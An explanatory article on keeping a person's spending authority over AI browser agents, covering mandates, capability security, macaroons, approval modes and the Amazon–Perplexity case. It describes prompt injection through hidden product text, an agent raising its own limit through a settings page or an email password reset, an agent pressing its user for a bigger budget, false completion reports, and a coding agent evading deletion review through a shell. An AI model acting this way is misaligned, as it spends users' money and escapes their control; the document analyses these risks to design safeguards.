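# Purchase limits for browser agents: how a person keeps authority over spending while an AI model does the buying

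## How a browser agent buys something, and with whose access

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms to carry out a task for a person. Developers offer these agents for booking tables, filling in forms and comparing products, and by late 2026 several could also pay. Purchase limits set how much an agent may spend per order and in total, which shops it may buy from, and when its permission to spend ends.

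Today's payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation of AP2, an open protocol for purchases by agents that Google announced in September 2025. When an agent clicks instead, the order that reaches the shop and the bank often looks the same, and it doesn't show what the person allowed. The agent also needs access to the person's accounts, and the usual kind of access lets it do much more than make the purchase.

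### One purchase, step by step

Ana wants running gear and is willing to let an agent buy it from two shops she names, for at most $120 per order and $300 in total, until the end of the month. The card the agent will use has a $5,000 limit. Suppose that for now she has only typed her conditions into the chat, and nothing else enforces them.

She asks for a pair of road-running shoes in her size. The agent now has her message and whatever the product adds to it. In auto browse, the agent mode of Google's Chrome browser, that includes her preferences and details she shared earlier, according to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* (as of 26 August 2026). Auto browse then shows her a plan, and she presses a button to start it.

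To search, the agent has to operate a browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the browser permissions that its model, Claude, needs for this. One lets Claude read the text of web pages, and another lets it click, type and take screenshots. The model works in a loop in which it receives a page, outputs an action, such as a click on a shoe size, and receives the resulting page.

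Here the model also starts to read text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where the model treats text on a page or in a message as an instruction even though the person didn't give it. A dishonest seller could hide a line in a product description, invisible to Ana, that tells the agent to add a second pair or choose the most expensive shipping. The model can't reliably tell such a line from Ana's own instructions because both reach it as text.

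Adding shoes to the cart doesn't commit Ana to buying them. The agent clicks the size and colour, or calls a function that the shop provides. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists updating a shopping cart as one use of such functions. But mistakes in the cart carry over to the order. Google warns that its agent may put the wrong quantity in the cart, and two pairs of $95 shoes would exceed Ana's limit of $120 per order.

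When a customer signs in, the shop's server sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data containing a long random identifier. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the server treats whoever presents it as the customer. This signed-in state is called a session, and it lasts until it expires or somebody signs out.

How the agent gets a session depends on where it runs. Auto browse in Ana's own Chrome has access to every site she is already signed in to. With her permission, Google's Password Manager can also sign it in to a site without showing the model the password. ChatGPT's desktop app can use either a built-in browser with separate sessions or an extension that works in her existing Chrome profile, with its cookies and open tabs, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI also runs a "cloud browser" for ChatGPT on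 a remote computer, which starts with none of her sessions. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as of 28 November 2026, says that when this browser reaches a login page, Ana types her password into a secure form that the model cannot see, and the session then persists for future tasks.

Hiding the password protects Ana against its theft but does little to limit the agent. After login, the agent can act through the open session without the password, as Notebookcheck pointed out in August 2026 when OpenAI's cloud browser began to accept logins.

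The stored card works in much the same way. A regular customer's account holds delivery addresses and a card on file, and the checkout page typically shows only the card's last four digits. The agent doesn't need the full number. It selects the card, and the shop, which stores the number or a reference to it, sends the charge.

The agent pays by clicking a button such as "Place order". Some newer schemes replace the card number at this point with a payment token that works only within set limits. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, works this way. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that once the person has approved a purchase, the card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number. The agent does give the shop the shipping address and contact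 details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

Finally, the shop shows an order number and the agent reports back to Ana, but its report may be wrong. Google says its agent may confirm a task as done when it is not. With ChatGPT Wallet, an approved payment does not necessarily mean the order was placed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Ana therefore has to look for the shop's own confirmation.

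### What else the session opens

None of these steps depended on Ana's figures. The $120, the $300, the two shops and the end of the month appear only in her message, so they restrict purchases only if the model follows it. The shop's server receives a valid session and a valid card. If the model misreads a price or a planted sentence misleads it, the first fixed limit is the card's $5,000, more than sixteen times what Ana meant to spend. Her bank's fraud checks may stop an unusual order before then, but they don't take her $300 into account.

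The agent can also visit sites other than the shop. Google states that auto browse can access the same sites as the person, including those where she is signed in. So if Ana is signed in to her card issuer's site and can change her spending controls there, the agent can raise the limit meant to restrain it. It could also add a new delivery address on the shop's account page.

An agent that tries to change the limit faces obstacles. Banks often end a session after a few idle minutes and ask for a fresh code before an important change. Google's agent is meant to ask for confirmation before it enters sites with highly sensitive financial data, and OpenAI has ChatGPT ask before it changes account permissions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of 30 August 2026, requires the user's explicit permission before Claude modifies permission settings. The agents' questions are useful,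 but they come from the agent's own software in the middle of a task. If one fails to appear, or Ana taps "allow" without reading it, the agent could change the limit.

A separate cloud browser reduces the exposure because the agent cannot use a bank session that Ana never opened there. On the shop's site, however, the agent can do nearly everything she can.

### The proposed remedy

The remedy is to keep the limits outside the conversation, where the agent cannot change them. Ana approves a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy, for how much, from whom and until when. She reads and signs it on a trusted surface, meaning a screen that the model cannot alter or operate, such as a prompt on her phone that needs her fingerprint. When the agent submits a purchase, a checker compares it with the mandate and accepts or refuses it. The checker is deterministic software outside the model, so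 it does not follow instructions planted on a web page. The agent pays with a token that works only for purchases the mandate allows. Ana can narrow or revoke the mandate at any time, but the model cannot enlarge it. The agent must not also have a session with her ordinary card on file, because it could then pay without going through the checker. AP2 is one attempt at such a system, with signed mandates that record constraints such as a budget.

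The signature is a digital signature, a value that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If someone later changes $120 to $1,200, the check fails. The signature doesn't show whether Ana read the text before she signed it.

### Which agents could pay in late 2026

*When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, distinguishes assisted shopping, in which the user explicitly approves each payment, from systems that buy with little or no further input once preset conditions are met. At the end of the year, the large AI companies' browser agents still required explicit approval by default, and one refused to buy at all. The most recent addition was ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents as the first wallet to combine hidden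 card details, a security check for every purchase and the card's existing protections.

| Product | Can it complete a purchase? | Where it stops for the person | Maker's page and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Yes, on supported sites; paid plans except Go | Asks for confirmation in the chat before a payment; some final steps remain with the person | OpenAI, 28 November 2026 |
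| ChatGPT Wallet, through OpenAI's personal agents ("dots") | Yes; ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US first | Requires a security check for every purchase | OpenAI, 13 November 2026 |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Yes, where the site allows it | Asks for confirmation before a purchase | OpenAI, 5 September 2026 |
| Auto browse in Chrome | Possible | May ask the person to take over and finalise the payment | Google, 26 August 2026 |
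| Claude in Chrome | No | Purchases prohibited in every permission mode | Anthropic, 30 August 2026 |

The stops differ in strength. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is designed to" ask first when it uses the cloud browser. When Google launched auto browse in January 2026, The Decoder reported the company's assurance that the agent pauses before completing a purchase. By August, Google's help page said only that the agent "may" hand over such steps, listed a purchase without the user's permission among the possible mistakes, and told users that they are responsible for the result. With ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a token only after the person reviews the items, the total and the card, then passes a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. An agent that skipped this approval would have nothing to pay with, unless the shop already had Ana's card on file.

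Claude in Chrome would fill Ana's basket but would not make the purchase. The ban on purchases applies even in the mode that skips all approvals. This matters because the newer version of the side panel starts in a mode where Claude reviews its own actions for safety and asks for approval less often.

Ana will not find a place to enter a $120 limit in these browser agents. The settings that the three makers describe control which websites an agent can use. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, she can allow her two shops and block others. The Decoder reported that Google's auto browse is supposed to respect a set budget, but Google's help page describes no control that would enforce one. OpenAI expects to let ChatGPT Wallet users pre-approve purchases within spending limits, product categories or time periods, but the first release included none of these options.

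Several shopping assistants outside the browser follow the same approval pattern. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Meta's agent Muse has a similar check for each purchase. Muse has over 10 million users, according to The Indian Express. On Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, agents prepare the purchase and the buyer approves it, as EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reported on 18 October. Reporters at the Utah news outlet KSL tried an Amazon tool that goes further by watching a product's price and buying the product when the price drops far enough.

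Older descriptions of agent shopping often cover discontinued products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date its Atlas browser would stop working. OpenAI's Instant Checkout feature had let people pay merchants inside ChatGPT. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the retailers had turned to other solutions by March after lacklustre results.

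Ana can use one of these agents only if her two shops also allow it. Retailers decide whether to let an agent in, as PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) observes. Amazon has blocked Muse, and Delta and United Airlines ban purchases by agents, according to Engadget.

Walmart's plan comes closest to what Ana wants. On 21 October it announced a separate profile for each agent on a customer's account, as the Polish trade article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reported in November. Walmart promised the profiles within a month. By default, the customer approves every purchase. The customer can instead let the agent spend up to a limit (Walmart's examples were $50, $100 and $200), but Walmart may still ask for approval below it. Walmart also forbids agents to change payment methods. However, each profile covers only one retailer, while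 Ana's $300 is a total across two shops, and neither shop can count what she has spent at the other.

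## Authority, permission and execution told apart

Under Walmart's plan, the customer sets the agent's purchase limit, Walmart's software accepts or refuses each order, and the agent does the shopping. People use the word "authorised" for all three, which makes it hard to say what went wrong when an agent buys something it shouldn't have.

Authority is the person's power to grant, change and withdraw permission to spend. Ana has it because she is the cardholder. Permission is the set of purchases that the payment system will accept from the agent at a given moment. Execution is the work of searching, choosing, filling the basket and submitting the payment.

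An agent's permission can narrow as it spends, even if the mandate stays the same. Suppose the agent has spent S dollars of Ana's budget. A new order of p dollars is within its permission if the order goes to one of her two shops before the month ends, p ≤ 120, and S + p ≤ 300. On the first day S is zero, so a $95 order is permitted. After orders of $110 and $100, S is 210, and the same $95 order is not permitted because it would bring the total to $305.

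The purchases the payment system accepts can also differ from the ones Ana wants. While her conditions existed only in the chat, the payment system permitted the agent to spend the card's full $5,000.

### Each can exist without the others

Before Ana signs a mandate and after she revokes it, she has authority, but the agent has no permission and is doing no work.

Permission can exist without authority. If a thief takes Ana's phone, knows her PIN and approves a $2,000 mandate, the payment system will accept purchases under it. The thief had no authority to grant that permission, but it lasts until it expires or someone revokes it, even if no agent ever starts shopping.

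An agent can also keep working without permission to spend. If Ana's mandate expires while the agent is still comparing shoes, the agent may still fill a basket and click "Place order", but the checker will refuse the payment. Claude in Chrome fills baskets, although Anthropic never lets it pay. A sentence planted on a web page can even make an agent start filling a basket that nobody asked for.

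### Who holds which power

| Power | Ana | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant a mandate | Yes, on a trusted surface | No |
| Widen it | Yes, by approving a new one | No, but it may ask |
| Narrow or revoke it | Yes, at any time | Harmless if the system allows it |
| Approve a purchase afterwards | Yes, for example shoes that came to $126 with postage | No, but it may report the purchase |
| Choose products and fill the basket | Yes | Yes |
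| Submit a payment | Yes, with her own card | Only within its permission |

A mandate must never let the agent widen it. Suppose Ana added a clause that let the agent raise her $300 total by $50 whenever it found a good offer. If the agent could use the clause only once, her real limit would be $350, and she could have written that instead. If the clause remained in force after each use, the $300 would not limit the agent's spending, because it could keep adding $50 and reach the card's $5,000 after 94 uses.

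Letting an agent edit its own mandate also creates a practical risk, because someone who can trick it into buying a $900 watch can just as easily trick it into raising its limit first. Such an agent is in effect an administrator of its own limit, and company computer systems have the same weakness in their administrators. Computer scientist Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, explains that administrators and their accounts are part of the mechanism that limits everyone else, so everything the system protects is vulnerable if they are corrupt or confused.

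An agent that narrows its own permission, by contrast, can't spend more as a result. At worst, it fails to buy the shoes. The formal version of the rule therefore forbids an agent only from enlarging its permission.

### What "authority" means in computer security

Security researchers use two of these words, permission and authority, differently. In object-capability security, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it, and the reference gives it permission. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* defines permissions as the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly. A program's authority covers all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

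They illustrate this with a password file on a Unix computer and two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob doesn't. But if Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, even though Bob's permissions never changed. In this sense, an agent can have a lot of authority that nobody meant to give it. Ana's authority, as defined above, is the power to decide, which the agent should never have.

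Miller and Shapiro mainly object that ordinary systems give programs far too much authority. A game of Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. But it can do everything its user can, so it could search her email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

"Capability Myths Demolished" compares two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives only two names, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still has it. An agent with Ana's open session and a message about $300 resembles the first command, while a payment token tied to her mandate resembles the two open files in the second.

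The wider sense of authority is useful because it catches routes that a spending limit misses. Suppose Ana's wallet enforces the $300 correctly, and she also lets the agent read her email so that it can track deliveries. The agent could then take the following steps:

1. It opens the wallet's login page and clicks "Forgot password".
2. The wallet service emails Ana a reset link.
3. The agent opens the email, follows the link and chooses a new password.
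4. It signs in as Ana and raises the total to $5,000.

The agent's permission to spend stayed at $300 until the last step, but its authority in Miller's sense reached $5,000 as soon as Ana connected her mailbox. The wallet's developer can prevent this by requiring Ana's fingerprint for every increase in the spending limit, as long as the procedure for a lost phone doesn't rely on email.

Miller and Shapiro also discuss how to bound such effects. If no chain of access leads from the agent to the wallet's settings, an analyst can be confident that the agent can't change them. If a chain exists, the map of permissions shows only that the agent might be able to change them, and the analyst has to examine how each program along the chain behaves. The mailbox creates such a chain, but the fingerprint check can stop the agent from using it to change the settings. *Permission and Authority Revisited*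 (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms because Miller's thesis had defined them only informally.

Lawyers use "authority" differently, to mean what a principal has empowered an agent to do, or has led others to believe it may do. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, warns against treating machine-readable permissions as conclusive proof of that authority. In its example, a user asks an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery, all below its spending threshold and within its substitution rule. The user can still dispute that the instruction covered this purchase, even though the permissions allowed it.

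### Measuring who can bring about an outcome

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures indirect effects. For each outcome on a list, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords, it looks for every "minimal sufficient coalition", a group of parties (people or models) who can bring about the outcome together but could not if any one of them dropped out.

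One example is a bank that wants to compensate a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, no group can make the payment. If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is enough. If a reviewer must approve each payment, the payment is still possible, but the smallest group that can make it has two members, the handler and the reviewer.

Three scores follow from these groups:

- System Authority is the share of listed outcomes that some group can bring about.
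- Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group, counted over the outcomes that are possible.
- Principal Authority measures one party. For each outcome, that party scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest coalition that includes it, or 0 if none does, and the researchers average this over the whole list.

Chen and colleagues applied the scores to 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode). They used a list of 599 outcomes, the agents' source code and experiments in simulated environments. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, for example, the model could bring about 318 of the outcomes on its own and 279 with the user's approval, so it scored (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

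| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Average size of smallest group | Model's own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |

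The names of the modes were a poor guide to these results. "Full Access" made only two more outcomes possible, but it let the model bring about alone the 279 that had needed a second party. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the model's ordinary file-editing tool, but the model can still edit files through shell commands. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes there fell from 552 to 76.

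The researchers also found ways around some approval rules. Codex rejects certain file-deletion commands or sends them to a reviewer. But the model could start a shell, which the rules allowed, and then type the same command into it without a second check. Inside the project folder, this let the model delete files without review. Outside it, the deletion still failed because a sandbox restricted what the shell could reach. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish "request mediation", which inspects individual requests, from a "resource boundary", which limits what any admitted request can do.

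None of the three systems is a shopping agent, and the scores describe what is possible, not how often it happens or how much harm it would do. But the method also applies to Ana's wallet. If the outcome is "the agent's total rises above $300" and the only parties are Ana and the agent, Ana is the only minimal coalition in a sound design. Once the agent can read her email, the agent alone is a second minimal coalition. The smallest coalition has one member in both cases, so Authority Separation would stay the same, but the agent's own score on this outcome would rise from 0 to 1. The test for a mandate is whether every group that can raise the limit includes Ana.

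### An agent that can open the settings page

Ana might use one browser profile for everything and stay signed in to her wallet there. An agent working in that profile can open the wallet's settings and change the limit per order to $1,000 and the total to $3,000. When it then orders a $900 treadmill from one of her two shops, the checker checks the order against the mandate on file and correctly accepts it. The wallet's records show that the change came from Ana's own session.

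Authority and permission remain distinct even though the agent has just used a power that belongs to Ana. It could do so because the wallet recognises her by her session cookie, which the agent's browser also sends. If the wallet accepts only mandates signed with a key on Ana's phone, the agent can't use the settings page to create a wider one, unless the page also lets a signed-in user register a new phone.

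Blocking the address of the settings page may not stop the agent from raising its spending limit. The agent might still reach the setting through the wallet's support chat or the password reset, much as OpenCode's model could still edit files through the shell. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the confirmations that browser agents request before changing account permissions are request mediation. A wallet that requires a fingerprint for every increase sets a resource boundary, which holds even when the agent's software fails to request confirmation.

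### An agent that asks for more

An agent without access to the settings can still ask Ana to change them. Suppose it finds the shoes for $139 and writes that this is the last pair in her size, the offer ends tonight and a $150 limit would cover the price. Ana opens the wallet on her phone, approves a new mandate and gets the shoes.

By the definitions above, nothing has gone wrong, because Ana used her authority to expand the agent's permission. In Miller's sense, however, the agent raised its own limit through Ana, much as Bob read the file through Alice. How far it can raise the limit this way depends on how readily she agrees. Chen and colleagues count a human approver as a full party no matter how carefully that person reads. They acknowledge this limitation, citing Anthropic's finding that people accept most permission prompts.

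Separating authority from permission guarantees that Ana makes the decision, but not that she will decide well. A trusted surface helps a little because the wallet's software writes the text on it, so it can show the old limit beside the new one and leave out the agent's sales pitch. But Ana will already have read the pitch in the chat, and unless she looks at the shop's page herself, she has only the agent's word for the claim about the last pair.

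### A shop that refuses agents

Ana's authority covers her money but not the shop's website, as the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". "Authorization" here concerns access to Amazon's computers, not spending.

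Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case went on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reported that she relied on an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had caused messages to appear on Facebook.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses the site and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

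The ruling covers only "access" under the hacking law and a similar California statute. The court expressly left other claims open, including tort claims. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ if a developer's own servers contacted the shop. That matters for products like ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer rather than the customer's.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At about the same time, it began blocking Meta's agent Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December,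 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The judge has not yet decided whether Amazon is right on those claims.

If it is the user who accesses the shop, the user may also be responsible for that access. The appeals court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's customers, and he sees no easy answer. He thinks it would be bad if people had to research whether they had permission to visit each website, but Amazon had also made its wishes clear.

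A valid mandate may not be enough for Ana, because a shop can refuse to serve her agent even when her payment system would accept a $95 order. The pop-up that Muse's users saw on Amazon cited the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Before Ana names a shop in her mandate, she has to check whether its terms allow her to send an agent.

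## Why the holder of a mandate cannot enlarge it

Even if both of Ana's shops admit her agent, her $300 limit protects her only if neither the agent nor an attacker who controls it can raise the limit to $3,000. Systems that grant limited permissions usually prevent this by letting the holder of a mandate add conditions to it but never remove any.

### The rule

A mandate is a test. The checker applies it to a proposed purchase and to the record of purchases it has already accepted, and the answer is yes or no. With p again as the price of the proposed purchase (zero or more) and S as the sum already spent, and with s for the shop and t for the time, the mandate accepts the purchase if four conditions hold:

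- p ≤ c, the maximum per order
- s is on P, the list of shops
- t is before T, the expiry time
- S + p ≤ B, the total budget

If the holder adds a condition, the new mandate accepts a purchase only when the old mandate accepts it and the new condition holds. Let A be the set of all combinations of purchase and past spending that the old mandate accepts, and let C be the set of those that meet the new condition. The new mandate accepts A ∩ C, which is a subset of A.

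The holder can narrow Ana's mandate by adding "p ≤ 80", but adding "p ≤ 500" changes nothing, because "p ≤ 120" is still on the list and the checker requires both. If the mandate instead had a single "maximum per order" field that the holder could overwrite, the holder could raise her limit to $500.

The definition has to include past spending because a narrower mandate can lead to a purchase that the wider one would have refused. Under Ana's original mandate, the agent could buy two items at $110 each, and the checker would then refuse a $95 pair of shoes because the total would reach $315. If the agent first adds "p ≤ 100", the checker refuses both $110 items and later accepts the shoes. But when past spending is the same, the narrower mandate never allows a purchase that the wider one would refuse.

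Only the fourth condition limits the agent's total spending. With only the $120 maximum per order, the agent could place 41 orders and spend $4,920 of the card's $5,000. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026), a survey of payment systems for agents, describes the same weakness. If a system checks each payment separately, a series of valid payments can break the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing.

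### How a macaroon seals each condition

If the agent holds the mandate as a file, it could try to edit that file. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that makes such edits useless. Its holder can add conditions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a text and returns a short code. Only someone with the key can recompute that code or produce the right one for a new text, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

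Suppose Ana's wallet service issues her mandate as a macaroon. It has a secret root key K and picks a random identifier for the mandate. It then computes a chain of codes in which each code becomes the key for the next, so that sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), condition_i):

```
sig_0 = HMAC(K,     identifier)
sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, "order at most 120")
sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, "shop is A or B")
sig_3 = HMAC(sig_2, "before the end of the month")
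sig_4 = HMAC(sig_3, "total at most 300")
```

The agent receives the identifier, the four conditions in plain text and sig_4. It never receives K or the earlier codes.

Now suppose it asks a second agent to buy socks for at most $30:

1. The first agent computes sig_5 = HMAC(sig_4, "order at most 30").
2. It passes on the identifier, all five conditions and sig_5, and keeps sig_4 to itself.
3. The second agent finds socks and sends the order to the wallet service together with the macaroon.
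4. The service starts from K, recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with sig_5.
5. If the codes match, it checks every condition against the order.

The second agent can't drop the $30 condition, because it would then have to present sig_4, which it doesn't have. If it changes "total at most 300" to "total at most 3000", the service computes a different code and refuses the order. The first agent can't remove the $300 condition either, because it lacks sig_3. But it can still use its own copy, which doesn't have the $30 condition, so an added condition restricts only those who receive the new copy.

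The service also refuses when it doesn't recognise a condition, because verification accepts only conditions that the service has found to be true.

The chain takes little time to compute. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. However, only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because verification requires K and anyone with K could rewrite the conditions. Ana's shops therefore couldn't check her mandate themselves. A public-key version would let them, but it would take more computing time.

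Macaroons are bearer credentials, like cookies, so a thief who copies one can spend within its conditions. The issuer can reduce this risk by adding a condition that limits use to a particular network address or requires fresh proof from another service that a particular user is logged in.

The macaroon includes the limit "total at most 300" but can't hold an up-to-date count of what the agent has spent, so the service must keep one. The service can store this count under the macaroon's identifier, which every derived copy carries.

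The service must also be careful when it adds features. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that introduces a delete command after issuing macaroons that don't restrict commands. They suggest refusing the new command to holders of old macaroons. A wallet that introduced subscriptions would need the same precaution, because none of Ana's four conditions mentions them.

### Why the mandate should travel with the order

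Sealed conditions don't help if the checker tests an order against the wrong mandate. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, misused a permission it had good reason to hold.

The program was a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in (SYSX)STAT, so the operators had licensed it to write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

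The compiler had two permissions (Hardy's word is "authority"), the user's and its own. It was supposed to use the user's permission to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify that to the operating system.

Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to other directories, even to SYSX, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two, and the company also had to control access to things other than files.

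Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who may not write to the billing records has no capability for them to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name is no longer enough to make the compiler write to it.

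Ana's agent could become a confused deputy too. Say her employer also lets it spend up to $2,000 on kit for the company's running team at one of the same shops. The shoes Ana wants cost $139, which is above her limit. If the payment request contains only the agent's name, a checker that looks up everything the agent may buy will find the employer's mandate and accept the order at the employer's expense. If the request has to include Ana's mandate, the checker tests the order against that mandate alone and refuses it.

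The agent still picks which mandate to present, and text planted on a page could make it pick the employer's. Ana and her employer can prevent this by using separate agents, each with only one mandate.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call Hardy's principle "No Designation Without Authority", where authority means the ability to access something. They contrast capabilities with access control lists, which record the users who may access each resource. With these lists, a program names a resource, and the system separately checks whether the program may use it.

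Capabilities also limit how access spreads. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, she needs references to both. So if no chain of references leads from Ana's agent to the part of the wallet that issues mandates, the agent and its helpers can't create one by passing references to each other.

### How much a hostile agent can spend

With these mechanisms in place, Ana's possible loss no longer depends on how the model behaves. The argument for that has five premises:

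1. Every payment the agent can cause passes the checker.
2. The checker is deterministic software.
3. The model can't write to the mandate or to the running total.
4. Ana approved the text that her key signed.
5. The limits concern things the checker can observe.

The running total S starts at zero. The checker accepts an order of p dollars only if S + p ≤ B, and then adds p to S. So S never exceeds B, whatever orders the agent tries and in whatever sequence. The agent's direct spending can't exceed Ana's $300 even if an attacker chooses every one of its actions, though it could still waste that money, for example on shoes in the wrong size.

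*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which agents run, use tools and start other agents. Its designers make the same pessimistic assumption, that planted text has already taken over the model, and try to ensure that the model can still do only what its grant allows. They make no promise about damage within the grant.

The first premise is hard to meet with ordinary cards. Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses issue cards and use their own software to approve or decline purchases. But according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe sometimes decides a purchase immediately, without sending a request to that software. When it does send one, the software has two seconds to respond. If the business has not connected any software, Stripe approves the purchase.

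Some agents that hold cryptocurrency have no checker. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "agent-as-wallet-holder" design, in which the model controls the wallet's private keys directly or has been given the power to sign transactions. A model with unrestricted control of the keys could send away everything in the wallet.

The first premise therefore holds only if the agent has no way to pay except with a token that the wallet issues after checking the order. Ana can help by deleting her stored card from the shop accounts the agent uses.

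Determinism, the second premise, doesn't make a checker correct. For example, version 0.0.3 of *Concordat*, a framework for AI agents that hand work to one another, accepted negative amounts when an agent split its budget with another agent (*Concordat*, 2026). An agent with $300 could have given away minus $200 and kept $500. The same version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

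The argument depends on the checker being correct. A deterministic checker is easier to test because the same order and the same total always produce the same answer. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, tested their budget protocol with programs that explored sequences of crashes, retries and duplicate messages. They also deliberately made faulty versions of the protocol and confirmed that the tests caught them. L3M's designers proved theorems about the checks in their code. They acknowledge that the theorems cover individual checks, and they offer arguments and tests for the system as a whole.

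The third premise may not hold when the agent runs on the same computer that stores its mandate. L3M keeps each agent's grant where the agent's file tools can't reach it, but Eisenach and colleagues admit that an agent with an unrestricted command line could change its own grant in a single step, with only a review prompt to stop it. A wallet service can avoid this by keeping the mandate and the total on its own server.

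Refunds and failed orders give the agent another way to influence the total. If the wallet subtracted an order from S whenever the agent reported that the order had failed, a hostile agent could report a failure after every successful purchase and spend the $300 repeatedly. The wallet should lower S only when it has proof from the shop or the card network that no payment will go through or that the money has come back.

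Ana may also have signed a figure that she didn't read, which would undermine the fourth premise. If she signs for $3,000, the agent still can't spend more than that, but $3,000 is no longer the loss she meant to accept. Eisenach and colleagues say that L3M enforces what the human chose but can't make the choice a good one. A trusted surface at least shows her the correct figure when she signs.

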